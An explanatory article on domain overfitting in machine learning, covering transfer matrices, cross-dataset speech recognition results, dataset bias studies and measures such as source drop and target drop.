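# Domain overfitting: measuring and controlling how models trained on one dataset perform on others

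## What domain overfitting is

Domain overfitting occurs when a machine-learning model scores well on test examples from the same dataset as its training data, but much worse on other datasets built for the same task. For example, a speech recogniser trained on audiobooks may transcribe other audiobooks almost perfectly but garble a telephone call. This matters because a published score often comes from a single dataset, while the people who rely on that score use the model on other data.

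In this field, a dataset is a collection of examples gathered and labelled by one procedure. Its domain is the set of conditions the examples come from, including topic, style, recording equipment, population, and the rules the labellers followed. Test data are in-domain if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. The dataset a model trains on is its source dataset, and a different dataset used to test it is a target dataset.

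Developers usually split a dataset into three parts. The training part is used to set the model's parameters, the numerical weights that turn an input into a prediction. The validation part guides choices that training leaves open, such as how large the model should be and when to stop training. Developers use the test part only at the end, to compute the score they report. Many developers now start with a base model, which has been pretrained on a very large general dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. They split this smaller dataset into the same three parts.

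### Why a held-out test part misses it

Ordinary overfitting occurs within one dataset. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that a flexible model can fit its training data completely and still be too specific to generalise to new samples. The test split reveals this because the model has never seen those examples and scores much lower on them than on the training data. The usual remedies also rely on held-out data. In early stopping, for instance, the developer ends training when the validation score stops improving.

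A test on held-out data from the same dataset does not detect domain overfitting. Developers normally split a dataset at random into training, validation and test parts, so any regularity that runs through the whole dataset is present in all three. If every recording in a speech dataset comes from the same kind of microphone, a model that depends on that microphone's sound does as well on the test part as on the training part. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish overfitting from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in one dataset but not in the task at large. An overfitted rule already fails on a test set from the same source, whereas a shortcut fails only on data of a different kind.

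The gap between the two tests can be wide. In *Domain Adaptation*, Foster, Kakade and Salakhutdinov (2011) trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell the digit 2 from the other even digits. Its error rate was about 0.5% on unseen even digits but 35% when it had to tell a 2 from odd digits. This is a harsh case, since no odd digit had appeared in training, but the 0.5% error rate gave no indication of the failure. In a related experiment, they trained a model to tell 2 from eight other digits, tested it on telling 2 from the one digit left out, and let it use more and more features of the image. The source and target scores diverged after only a few features.

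Their explanation is that the training data in that experiment held thousands of images but only eight domains ("2 against 0", "2 against 1" and so on), so the relevant sample size for predicting performance on a ninth domain is eight. By that count, a single dataset is a sample of one domain, however many examples it contains. More examples from the same source reduce ordinary overfitting but may do little to reduce domain overfitting.

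Domain overfitting is distinct from two other problems that can inflate a model's score on a dataset's own test set, even if the model would transfer well. One is contamination, where the training data includes test examples or near copies of them. The other is "creeping overfitting" (Torralba and Efros, 2011, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*), where a whole research community tunes its methods against one benchmark for years.

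### Four scores and three causes

In this invented example, the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. One dataset holds hotel reviews, labelled positive if the guest gave four or five stars and negative otherwise. The other holds short posts about phones, which paid readers labelled by their own judgement. Each dataset has 10,000 training examples, so the comparison is at matched size, with neither model getting more training data. A developer trains the same kind of model on each dataset, then tests each model on both test sets and scores it by the percentage of correct answers.

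| Trained on | Tested on hotels | Tested on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 92 | 70 |
| Phones | 80 | 78 |

A table of this form, with training sets as rows and test sets as columns, is called a transfer matrix. The hotel model drops 22 points, from 92 on hotels to 70 on phones, but only part of that drop is domain overfitting. Even the model trained on phones reaches only 78 on phones, where the posts are short, some are sarcastic, and the paid readers did not always agree with one another. Fourteen of the 22 points therefore reflect a harder test set, at least at this size and for this kind of model; a better model might get more than 78. The other eight points, from 78 down to 70, are the loss from training on hotels instead of phones.

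Those eight points could come from unfamiliar inputs or from different labelling rules. Phone posts are full of words such as "bricked" and "bloatware" that hotel guests never use, so the hotel model has had no chance to learn them. The labelling rules may also differ. A lukewarm "fine, does the job" would come with three stars on the hotel site, and so a negative label, while the paid readers mark it positive. The hotel model then gets the post wrong by applying its own rule correctly, and more hotel data won't help. Torralba and Efros give an extreme example: if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a race car, no reasonable algorithm trained on it will call the side view of a family sedan a car. The four scores can't distinguish the two causes. Relabelling a few hundred phone posts by the hotel rule would, because the hotel model's score on them would then rise only if the different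 rules had caused some of its errors.

In the bottom row, the phone model scores 12 points below the model trained on hotels, even though it does slightly better on hotels (80) than on its own test part (78). Comparing only the phone model's two scores would hide this gap. The same thing happens with real data. When Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images containing a person, the one trained on the PASCAL dataset scored 20.7 on PASCAL and 27.1 on average across five other datasets, some of which were much easier.

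Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a formal way to split such a drop. Write L(A, B) for the model's average error on inputs distributed as in A with labels that follow the pattern of B. Let P be the source, Q the target, and S a distribution concentrated on the inputs that are common in both. Then

L(Q, Q) − L(P, P) = [L(S, P) − L(P, P)] + [L(S, Q) − L(S, P)] + [L(Q, Q) − L(S, Q)].

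The first bracket is large when the target has more of the cases that the model already found hard in the source. The second bracket holds the inputs fixed and changes only the relation between input and label. The third bracket is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source. S is estimated by training a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples, then giving most weight to the examples it cannot place with confidence.

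The running example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. If the first bracket dominates, reweighting the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland's population may be enough. If the middle bracket is large, the remedy is to collect new labels from Maryland or more facts about each person. If the last bracket is large, the remedy is to survey the groups that West Virginia lacks. The method needs some labelled target data, and it has no separate term for a target that is hard for every model. That difficulty is spread over the three brackets, so the method does not replace training a model on the target itself as a check.

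### Transfer with and without training on the target

All the scores above come from direct transfer, which means testing on a target dataset without training on it. A developer may instead give the model some target examples before testing, usually by fine-tuning. This measures something different and normally gives much better scores.

Papers use "generalization" and "transfer" inconsistently. *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019), a study of ten question-answering datasets, uses "generalization" for testing without any target examples and "transfer" for testing after training on some. *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study of automatic speech recognition, uses "transfer" and "direct transfer" for testing without target data, and treats fine-tuning on between ten minutes and 100 hours of target speech as a separate experiment. Torralba and Efros call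 testing without target data "cross-dataset generalization". Readers who see that a model "transfers well" therefore have to check how many target examples it was trained on.

### The scores

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, suits the invented example. The experiments on real datasets mostly use four other scores:

- Word error rate (WER), for speech recognition: the number of wrong, extra and missing words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Lower is better, and many extra words can push it above 100%.
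- Exact match, for question answering: the percentage of predicted answers that are identical to one of the accepted answers.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the model returned is right) and recall (how much of what is right the model returned). In question answering, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) describes it as the overlap in words between the predicted and the accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "March 1871" and the model returns "in March 1871", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match gives nothing.
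- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for yes-or-no classification: the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "domain overfitting" comes from the speech study by Likhomanenko and colleagues. They trained the same model design separately on each of five public English datasets and tested every model on all five. Models trained on one dataset generally did badly on the others, and the researchers asked which datasets suffered most from "domain overfitting". They put the phrase in quotation marks and did not define it. They also warned that a dataset's size is hard to separate from its "in-domainness", meaning how close it is to the data that the model will face. For example, their Wall Street Journal dataset has about 80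 hours of speech, while LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, has 960. If the Wall Street Journal model does worse on other datasets, the cause could be the narrowness of read newspaper text or the smaller amount of training data.

Machine translation has a similar phrase with a narrower meaning. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) uses "overfitting to new domains" for cases where a model fine-tuned on a very small or repetitive dataset translates that material very well but does poorly on slight variations of it.

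The observation predates both phrases. In a 2011 experiment called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known image datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The datasets still differed when they used only cropped images of cars from five of them, and the classifier scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars in one dataset mostly faced sideways, and another had unusually many racing cars.

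Torralba and Efros then measured how much the differences between datasets affected performance. They used average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a system ranks the right images above the wrong ones. Classifiers trained to find images containing a car averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. Every classifier had the same number of training images, so training set size cannot explain the drop. Torralba and Efros suspected the selection of images, photographers' habits, inconsistent labels, and the choice of negative examples, which are the images used to represent "not a car". They tested the effect of negative examples on the related task of locating cars within images. When they added other datasets' negatives to the test, the score for the SUN09 dataset fell from 67.6 to 53.8.

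They also estimated that one car image from the LabelMe dataset was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL image for training a system tested on PASCAL. At that rate, modestly improving on a system trained with the 1,250 PASCAL images then available would have taken about 50,000 LabelMe images.

Networks can still tell datasets apart when the datasets are much larger. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a modern network on a million images from each of three web collections, and it named the right collection 84.7% of the time, against a chance level of 33.3%. Researchers dispute how much of this accuracy comes from the content of the pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, showed that the collections differ in typical image resolution, and that resizing every picture to a common format leaves traces of the original size. An extra resizing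 step cut the accuracy of their networks from 84–87% to 68–72%. When they grouped images by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the collections only 46.95% of the time. However, a simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.9%, so the contents do differ somewhat.

It is even easier to tell which dataset a medical image came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted four public chest X-ray datasets to one file format and size, cropped the images to the lungs, and still told the datasets apart with an F1 of about 99%. The datasets therefore differ in some way, but only testing on the other datasets can show whether that difference harms a model trained to find disease.

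Pretraining has reduced the loss from changing domains in some tasks. *EnSiTa* (2026), a trilingual translation benchmark, compares models across eight domains, and the distance between domains affected pretrained models less visibly than a model without pretraining. NLLB, one of the pretrained models, lost the most on film and television subtitles, where it scored 60.4 after training on subtitles and 56.9 after training on the best of the other domains.

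To measure a drop in performance between datasets, developers first test every model on every dataset. They then express the drop as a number and separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of similarity to the test data. Next, they measure how the datasets differ and find out what the model relies on. They then apply the remedies, which are pooled training (training one model on several datasets together), fine-tuning, and choosing validation data that matches the claim they want to make.

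## Testing every model on every dataset

The hotel and phone example needed only four scores. In 2020, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Facebook built a larger transfer matrix from five English speech datasets. Speech recognisers are now trained on far larger and more varied data, but the study is still a useful guide to the procedure because the researchers documented nearly every choice that goes into a matrix, including several that can distort it.

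### Building the matrix

The datasets must share a task and should differ in the conditions that matter to the model's users. The Facebook team used only English, for which several public datasets have hundreds of hours of transcribed speech.

| Dataset | Speech | Training hours | Sampling rate | Average training clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal (WSJ) | Newspaper text read aloud | 81.5 | 16 kHz | 7.8 s |
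| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 452 | 16 kHz | 6 s |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading Wikipedia sentences | 693 | 48 kHz | 5.7 s |
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 960 | 16 kHz | 12.3 s |
| Switchboard and Fisher | Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 8 kHz | 3.7 s |

The team then put all the recordings into one format. The datasets had three different sampling rates, so the team converted everything to 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. They then computed each recording's energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. Finally, they rescaled each recording to the same mean and variance, which removes most differences in overall loudness.

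Transcripts also need to be standardized. Common Voice transcripts contained capitals, punctuation and non-English characters, so the team lower-cased the text, stripped the punctuation and wrote out abbreviations such as "mr." as "mister". Data from the web takes more work. Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues (2025) assembled 25,000 hours of English speech from several public sources for *Loquacious Set*. They converted numerals to words, removed notes such as "applause" or "light music", and threw out sentences with more than four symbols. One source was 16,500 hours of YouTube videos labelled as English, of which they kept 9,200 hours after an automatic language check.

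The next step is to use the same architecture for every model, so that a difference between two rows comes from the training data and not the network's design. All the Facebook models were 270-million-parameter Transformers, a standard type of neural network, and produced their output one letter at a time.

A network this large can memorise 81.5 hours of speech much more easily than 2,300 hours, so the smaller dataset needs stronger measures against ordinary overfitting. The team therefore kept the architecture fixed but used validation data to tune these measures separately for each model, including how much of the network to switch off at random during training and how much of the audio to mask. Each row must describe a single finished model. If a developer picks the best version of a model separately for each column, the row combines results from several models, and the developer has used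 data from the targets to choose them.

Each single-dataset model took one to three days to train on 16 GPUs, but running a trained model on a few hours of test audio takes very little compute. A developer who has trained the models should therefore test them on as many datasets as possible.

Leaving out a test set can make a result ambiguous. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares training on its own new corpus, on Common Voice, and on both, for 11 languages. Training on Common Voice alone used three times as many clips as training on the new corpus alone, but the resulting character error rate, which counts mistakes in letters instead of words, was 3.5 points higher. All the test clips came from the new corpus, however, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to that. Testing on Common Voice clips too would have shown how much of the gap came from training and testing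 on the same corpus.

The Facebook team added a row to the basic matrix for a pooled model, which had the same architecture but trained for 14 days on all five datasets, which total about 4,500 hours. The team also added columns for speech that none of the models had trained on.

### Reading the matrix

These are the word error rates on the test parts. No model had help from a separate language model.

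| Trained on | WSJ | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | LibriSpeech (clean) | Switchboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 11.7 | 42.1 | 78.0 | 32.7 | about 69 | 50.4 |
| TED-LIUM | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 12.4 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Common Voice | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 36.3 | 46.9 | 31.2 |
| LibriSpeech | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 17.4 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 14.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
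| All five (pooled) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The averages also include a harder LibriSpeech test set and a second set of telephone calls, with each dataset counted once. The WSJ model's Switchboard figure was calculated backward from its row average.

The diagonal, from 11.7 at the top left to 6.9 at the bottom right, holds each model's score on its own dataset. These are the scores that a paper with only one dataset would report, and they are little help in judging which model is best. The Common Voice model has the worst diagonal score, 15.4, but its test set consists of recordings that volunteers made on whatever microphone they had.

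Comparisons down a column are safer because the test set stays the same. Surprisingly, all four models trained on other datasets beat the WSJ model in the WSJ column. Newspaper text read aloud clearly is easy for a recogniser trained on enough speech, and 81.5 hours was too little for a network of this size. When other models beat a dataset's own model, the diagonal score is a poor baseline for measuring how much they lost by training on different data. The Common Voice results are closer to what one would expect, since even the best model trained on other data, the LibriSpeech model, made about twice as many errors as the Common Voice model.

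Differences along a row reflect both how well the model transfers and how hard each test set is, as in the hotel row. The LibriSpeech model went from 2.7 on audiobooks to 27.6 on telephone calls. The telephone model got 6.9 on the same calls, so only a small part of that increase comes from telephone speech being harder. The WSJ row is the worst by a wide margin, though this may be partly because the dataset contains so little speech.

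Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal show whether transfer works equally well in both directions. It nearly does between TED talks and audiobooks, where the error rates are 12.4 and 13.0, but not between TED talks and telephone calls. The telephone model scored 12.4 on TED talks, 4.5 points worse than the TED model, while the TED model scored 23.6 on Switchboard telephone calls, 16.7 points worse than the telephone model. A developer who tested only one direction would have judged these two datasets either close or far apart, depending on the direction.

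The four models trained on other datasets had error rates between 29.9% and 78.0% on Common Voice, and the Common Voice model did poorly on every other dataset except WSJ. The researchers took this as a sign that Common Voice is very different from the other datasets. One possible reason is clip length. Common Voice training clips average 5.7 seconds and vary little in length. The Common Voice model had an error rate of 68.5% on TED-LIUM's validation part, where clips average 11.3 seconds, and 47.0% on its test part, where they average 8.1 seconds. The other single-dataset models' scores on the two parts differed by no more than seven points. The team did not test this explanation. Cutting the same recordings to different lengths would be a fair test.

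The pooled model beat every single-dataset model on every test set in the table, including the one that matched each model's own training data. One network therefore had enough capacity for all five kinds of speech. Explaining why pooling succeeds here and fails elsewhere requires different experiments.

### Speech that no model had trained on

The pooled model had trained on all five datasets, so every column in the table was in-domain for it and its average of 6.6 is not evidence of transfer. To test transfer to new speech, the team ran all the models on two more datasets. One was an in-house set of public social-media videos, which the team sorted into clean, noisy and extreme recordings. The other was CHiME-6, a set of conversations recorded in people's homes by distant microphones.

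| Trained on | Videos, clean | Videos, noisy | Videos, extreme | CHiME-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 66.3 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 95.8 |
| TED-LIUM | 24.1 | 32.0 | 44.1 | 70.5 |
| Common Voice | 65.4 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 28.5 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 79.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 28.8 | 33.8 | 44.7 | 67.0 |
| All five | 16.0 | 22.4 | 32.9 | 56.9 |
| All five, then added noise | 15.6 | 21.5 | 32.7 | 51.7 |
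| 5,000 hours of the videos | 14.6 | 19.1 | 27.9 | – |

The order of the single-dataset models depended on the test data. The LibriSpeech model had the best average on the public datasets, but the TED model did best on the clean and noisy videos, and the telephone model did best on CHiME-6. The Common Voice model was much better than the WSJ model on average, but the two were almost tied on the clean videos.

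The bottom row serves as the diagonal, showing how the same kind of model performs after training on 5,000 hours of the target itself. The pooled model, trained without any videos, came within 1.4 points of that model on the clean videos and within 5 points on the extreme ones. CHiME-6 was much harder. A recogniser that the organisers of a 2020 competition trained on CHiME-6 data reached 51.3, and the best single model in the competition reached 38.6. Both used a language model, which the Facebook models did not. The best pooled model matched the organisers' baseline without training on CHiME-6 but was 13 points behind the competition's best single model.

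The row with added noise shows the pooled model after further training on altered recordings. The team mixed a random sound clip into a training example with a probability of 0.4, at a volume ranging from equal to the speech to far below it, and added room echo with a probability of 0.2. This cut the error rate by 5.2 points on CHiME-6 and by 0.9 points on the noisy videos, but slightly raised the average on the five public datasets, from 6.6 to 6.8. A developer who had looked only at the public test sets would have dropped a change that helped on both new collections.

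The team also fine-tuned the pooled model on small random samples of the video data. On the noisy videos, its error rate fell from 22.4 to 21.6 after ten minutes of audio, 19.2 after one hour, 17.8 after ten hours and 17.4 after 100 hours. The model trained on 5,000 hours of videos scored 19.1, so one hour was enough to roughly match it. One hour was also enough on the clean and extreme videos, and after ten hours the fine-tuned model had a lower error rate on all three. Adding noise during the earlier training helped when the team had only ten minutes or one hour of video, but no longer helped by ten hours.

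The team needed more than one hour of transcribed speech, however. They searched over learning rates and other settings for the fine-tuning, and their video validation set held 14.4 hours of transcribed speech. Someone with only one hour in total would have to tune on part of it or reuse settings from another project.

### Choices that distort the cells

A recording sampled at 8 kHz contains no sound above 4,000 Hz, and converting it to 16 kHz doesn't restore any. A telephone call therefore leaves the upper frequency bands of a model trained on wideband audio empty. The team limited its telephone-only model to frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so that model's inputs differed from the others'. This may explain some of the asymmetry between telephone calls and TED talks, since wideband recordings contain all the frequencies the telephone model uses, while telephone recordings lack some that the TED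 model uses.

Current speech recognisers are still sensitive to audio format. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used systems on recordings of English read speech, then on the same recordings converted to two telephone formats. The average word error rate rose from 4.1% to 10.4% for the landline format and to 5.2% for the older mobile one. The speakers and words were the same, so the whole increase came from the audio format.

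Differences in transcription style can distort a score just as much. Some datasets keep every "um" and repetition and others remove them; some write "seventy percent" and others "70%". *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Um and my findings from this is that, you know, small is beautiful". A recogniser that leaves out only "um" and "you know" makes three errors in 13 words, a word error rate of 23%, although the meaning is unchanged. Developers reduce such effects by using a normaliser, a program that rewrites both the transcript and the model's output in one style, before counting errors.

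The choice of normaliser can reverse a ranking. Koluguri and colleagues compared four recent models on examples that test capitals and punctuation. With a standard normaliser, which deletes both, Microsoft's Phi-4 came last at 3.93%, though all four models were within a point of each other. With a normaliser that preserved them, Phi-4 came first at 5.88% and the others scored between 9.4% and 10.1%. All the cells of a matrix must therefore use the same normaliser, and a developer cannot fill gaps with scores from other papers. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026), a study of real-time recognition, warns that its in-house normaliser makes its scores comparable with one another but not with published ones.

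The metric behind a published score also needs checking. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) retested a model whose developers had reported a word error rate of 13.96%. The new test found a word error rate of 35.4% and a character error rate of 13.8%, so the developers' figure was probably a mislabeled character error rate.

Vocabulary is a less visible choice. Many recognisers output word pieces, which are common letter sequences that a program extracts from the training transcripts. When the Facebook team built a set of word pieces for each dataset, the sets overlapped by less than 50%. Using them would have given each model output units suited to its own dataset, and the pooled model would have needed another set. The team avoided this problem by using the 26 letters, an apostrophe and a marker for word boundaries.

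The largest distortion comes from the language model, a second model, trained on text alone, that steers the recogniser towards likely word sequences. The team trained one for each dataset on text from that dataset's domain and used it on the matching test set. This lowered the LibriSpeech model's error rate on WSJ from 7.9 to 2.9, almost equal to the best published result of 2.8 and better than the 4.1 that the WSJ model reached with the same language model. Much of the knowledge of newspaper language behind the 2.9 came from newspaper text, so the result is not strictly direct transfer and does not show that a recogniser trained on audiobooks had mastered newspaper speech.

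| Trained on | Average without a language model | Average with language models fitted to each test domain |
|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 50.4 | 37.0 |
| LibriSpeech | 17.4 | 12.0 |
| All five | 6.6 | 5.4 |

A fairer method is to use one general language model for every column. The team trained one on Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages, and with it the pooled model again averaged 5.4. But it still favoured some test sets, cutting the error rate on Common Voice from 13.2 to 9.3 while raising it on clean LibriSpeech from 2.5 to 2.9, probably because old novels are unlike web pages. It is safest to report scores without any language model first, then with the same one throughout. Scores without a language model aren't possible for the growing number of recognisers that use a large language model to write the transcript, because they don't work without it.

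### Speech recognition since then

Developers now normally train speech recognisers on pooled data, as in the pooled row, but on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of speech, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-ASR on 40 million hours with rough transcripts. Developers often don't disclose what their training data contain, so a modern comparison usually has systems as rows and test sets as columns, with no diagonal of in-domain results.

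*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known table of this kind, a public ranking of speech recognition systems. In March 2026 it covered 86 systems. The main English ranking uses eight test sets of short clips, including audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. The best system, from Cohere, had an average word error rate of 5.42%, and Whisper large v3 had 7.44%. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, the best system averaged 7.32% and the best system with open weights averaged 9.73%.

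Average error rates can hide large differences between test sets. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports an average error rate of 8.28% for a conversational system that transcribes speech as it arrives, but the system's error rate is 3.19% on clean LibriSpeech, 13.54% on meetings and 14.04% on earnings calls. Common Voice is also still difficult. The largest model that Parcollet and colleagues trained on their 25,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 12.0% on Common Voice, compared with 4.6% on the harder LibriSpeech test part, even though its training data included 1,600 hours of Common Voice.

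Speech recognizers still make far more errors on conversation than on read speech. The seven systems that Tay and colleagues tested had an average error rate of 4.1% on English read speech and 19.9% on English conversation. The gap was about as large in Japanese (5.1% and 19.7%) and Korean (5.9% and 19.5%), where they counted errors in characters. Inserting a few short bursts of noise between stretches of speech raised the average to only 6.7% on read English but to 87.6% on English conversation, so a test on read speech alone would have made the effect of noise look minor.

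Accents show a similar pattern, and more training data has not reliably fixed it. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English that none of the systems' developers had used for evaluation. Each dataset's standard accent, American or southern British, was compared with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese English, and it narrowed significantly over the years in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those two, even the system that did best on Vietnamese English had an error rate 10 points higher on it than on American English.

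*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) contains an even larger contrast. The large versions of Whisper and Conformer had error rates of about 38% on its Nepali-accented recordings, compared with published rates of 2–3% on clean LibriSpeech. The LibriSpeech figures come from the developers' documentation, so differences in scoring and recording conditions account for an unknown part of the gap.

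For languages with little data, developers still train on one or two datasets, and the old kind of matrix still applies. One Pashto model had a reported error rate of 14% on its own Common Voice test set, but 35% on a later release of Common Voice and 59% on FLEURS, a set of Wikipedia sentences read aloud in many languages. In the same comparison, a model trained on FLEURS with altered copies of the recordings had an error rate of 35.1% on both FLEURS and Common Voice. That agrees with the Facebook team's result on added noise, although equal error rates can also mean that one test set is easier.

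Starting from a large pretrained model can reduce the loss in performance on other datasets. *WAXAL* (2026), a study of African languages, fine-tuned the same pretrained model on either its new dataset of spontaneous speech or FLEURS, then tested both versions on both datasets. Across six languages, training on the other dataset instead of the matching one made results on average 7 points worse on the new recordings and 6 points worse on FLEURS, though the gap reached 16 points for Luganda. Transfer can still be better in one direction than the other. *Swivuriso* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper separately on its new South African dataset and on older recordings, and the model trained on the new data transferred better. The researchers conclude that the new dataset covers a wider range of speech, but a larger training set could produce the same difference.

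Developers now know the public test sets well, so scores on them may no longer show how a model performs on unfamiliar data. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many mistakes. They found places where the transcript contradicts the audio and counted how often 11 openly available speech recognition models reproduced the mistake. The six models with the lowest error rates, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced it in 18–30% of cases, while every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more did so in 10% or fewer.

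The models' tendency to match VoxPopuli's faulty transcripts depended on the sound of the recordings. It usually persisted when a synthetic voice copied a speaker from the test set, but weakened in many models when the voice was generic or copied someone who had spoken in Parliament in June 2026, after all the models had finished training. Part of these models' lead on VoxPopuli therefore comes from reproducing its errors. The researchers could not establish whether the tendency came from leaked data, choosing models by their benchmark scores, or something else in training. Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, added private test sets in May 2026 but left them out of the default average.

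## Expressing the loss as a number

A transfer matrix is too large to quote, so researchers usually reduce it to a single figure for how much performance a model loses on other datasets. Several formulas exist, and for the same matrix, the choice of formula can change which model appears to lose more, or whether a model appears to have lost anything.

### Source drop and target drop

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) builds its measures from three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source dataset, TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target, and ST is the score of the source-trained model on the target.

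- Source drop = SS − ST. This is the raw gap that most papers report.
- Target drop = TT − ST. This is the loss compared with a model trained on the target.

The source drop equals the target drop plus the in-domain difference, SS − TT. For an error rate such as WER, the subtractions are reversed so that a positive drop still means a loss. A third common measure is ST / TT, the source-trained model's score on the target domain as a share of the target-trained model's score there.

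Four pairs from the speech matrix show how the measures diverge. All figures are word error rates without a language model.

| Trained on → tested on | Own test | Target test | Target's own model | Source drop | Target drop | Errors relative to target's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech → Common Voice | 2.7 | 29.9 | 15.4 | 27.2 | 14.5 | 1.9 times |
| Common Voice → LibriSpeech (clean) | 15.4 | 36.3 | 2.7 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 13.4 times |
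| LibriSpeech → WSJ | 2.7 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 5.2 | −3.8 | 0.7 times |
| Common Voice → WSJ | 15.4 | 9.7 | 11.7 | −5.7 | −2.0 | 0.8 times |

The LibriSpeech model appears to lose 27.2 points on Common Voice, but even the model trained on Common Voice gets 15.4% of the words wrong there. So 12.7 points of that apparent loss, nearly half, come from Common Voice being a harder test. This split is approximate because the Common Voice model had less training speech and might have done better with more.

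In the first two rows, source drop and target drop rank the models in opposite order. The LibriSpeech model has the larger source drop when the two models swap test sets. But the Common Voice model has more than twice the target drop, because it makes 13 times as many errors on clean audiobooks as a model trained on them.

The target drops on WSJ are negative because the undertrained WSJ model is a poor reference. The LibriSpeech model does 5.9 points worse than the pooled model's 2.0%. For a target drop to be informative, the target-trained model needs enough data and its own tuning.

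Calderon and colleagues sort pairs of datasets into four cases by the signs of the source drop and the target drop. In the "classic" case, such as LibriSpeech to Common Voice, both drops are positive. In the "observed" case, such as LibriSpeech to WSJ, only the source drop is positive. In the "no challenge" case, neither is positive. In the "unobserved" case, only the target drop is positive, which makes this case the easiest to miss. The invented phone-review model is an example, with a source drop of −2 and a target drop of 12.

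Ratios need care because they depend on whether a developer counts successes or failures. If 100 minus the WER serves as a rough accuracy, the LibriSpeech model keeps 83% of the Common Voice model's accuracy on Common Voice, yet it makes almost twice as many errors. Ratios can also mislead when guessing scores above zero. An AUROC of 0.60 is 80% of an AUROC of 0.75, but guessing gives 0.50, so the model has kept only 40% of the improvement over guessing.

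A developer who wants to tell users how much worse an existing model will do on their data should report the source drop, which requires labelled test examples from the target but no new training. The target drop is the better guide to whether collecting target training data would help. Ratios are useful for comparing losses across targets with very different error rates, as long as the raw scores appear beside them.

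### Results across seven language tasks

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models. Within each task, they gave every domain the same amount of labelled data so any domain could serve as source or target. The table gives results for one large fine-tuned model per task. The first four tasks use F1, and the last three use BERTScore, which measures how close a generated text is in meaning to a reference text.

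| Task | Average in-domain | Average out-of-domain | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Natural language inference | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Question generation | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
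| Summarisation | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Title generation | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Most of the average losses are small, partly because the domains were mainly different topics within similar data, such as questions about history or geography. The researchers expected larger drops between datasets with different labelling rules. In the speech matrix, where each dataset came from a separate project, the average drop is about 21.6 points.

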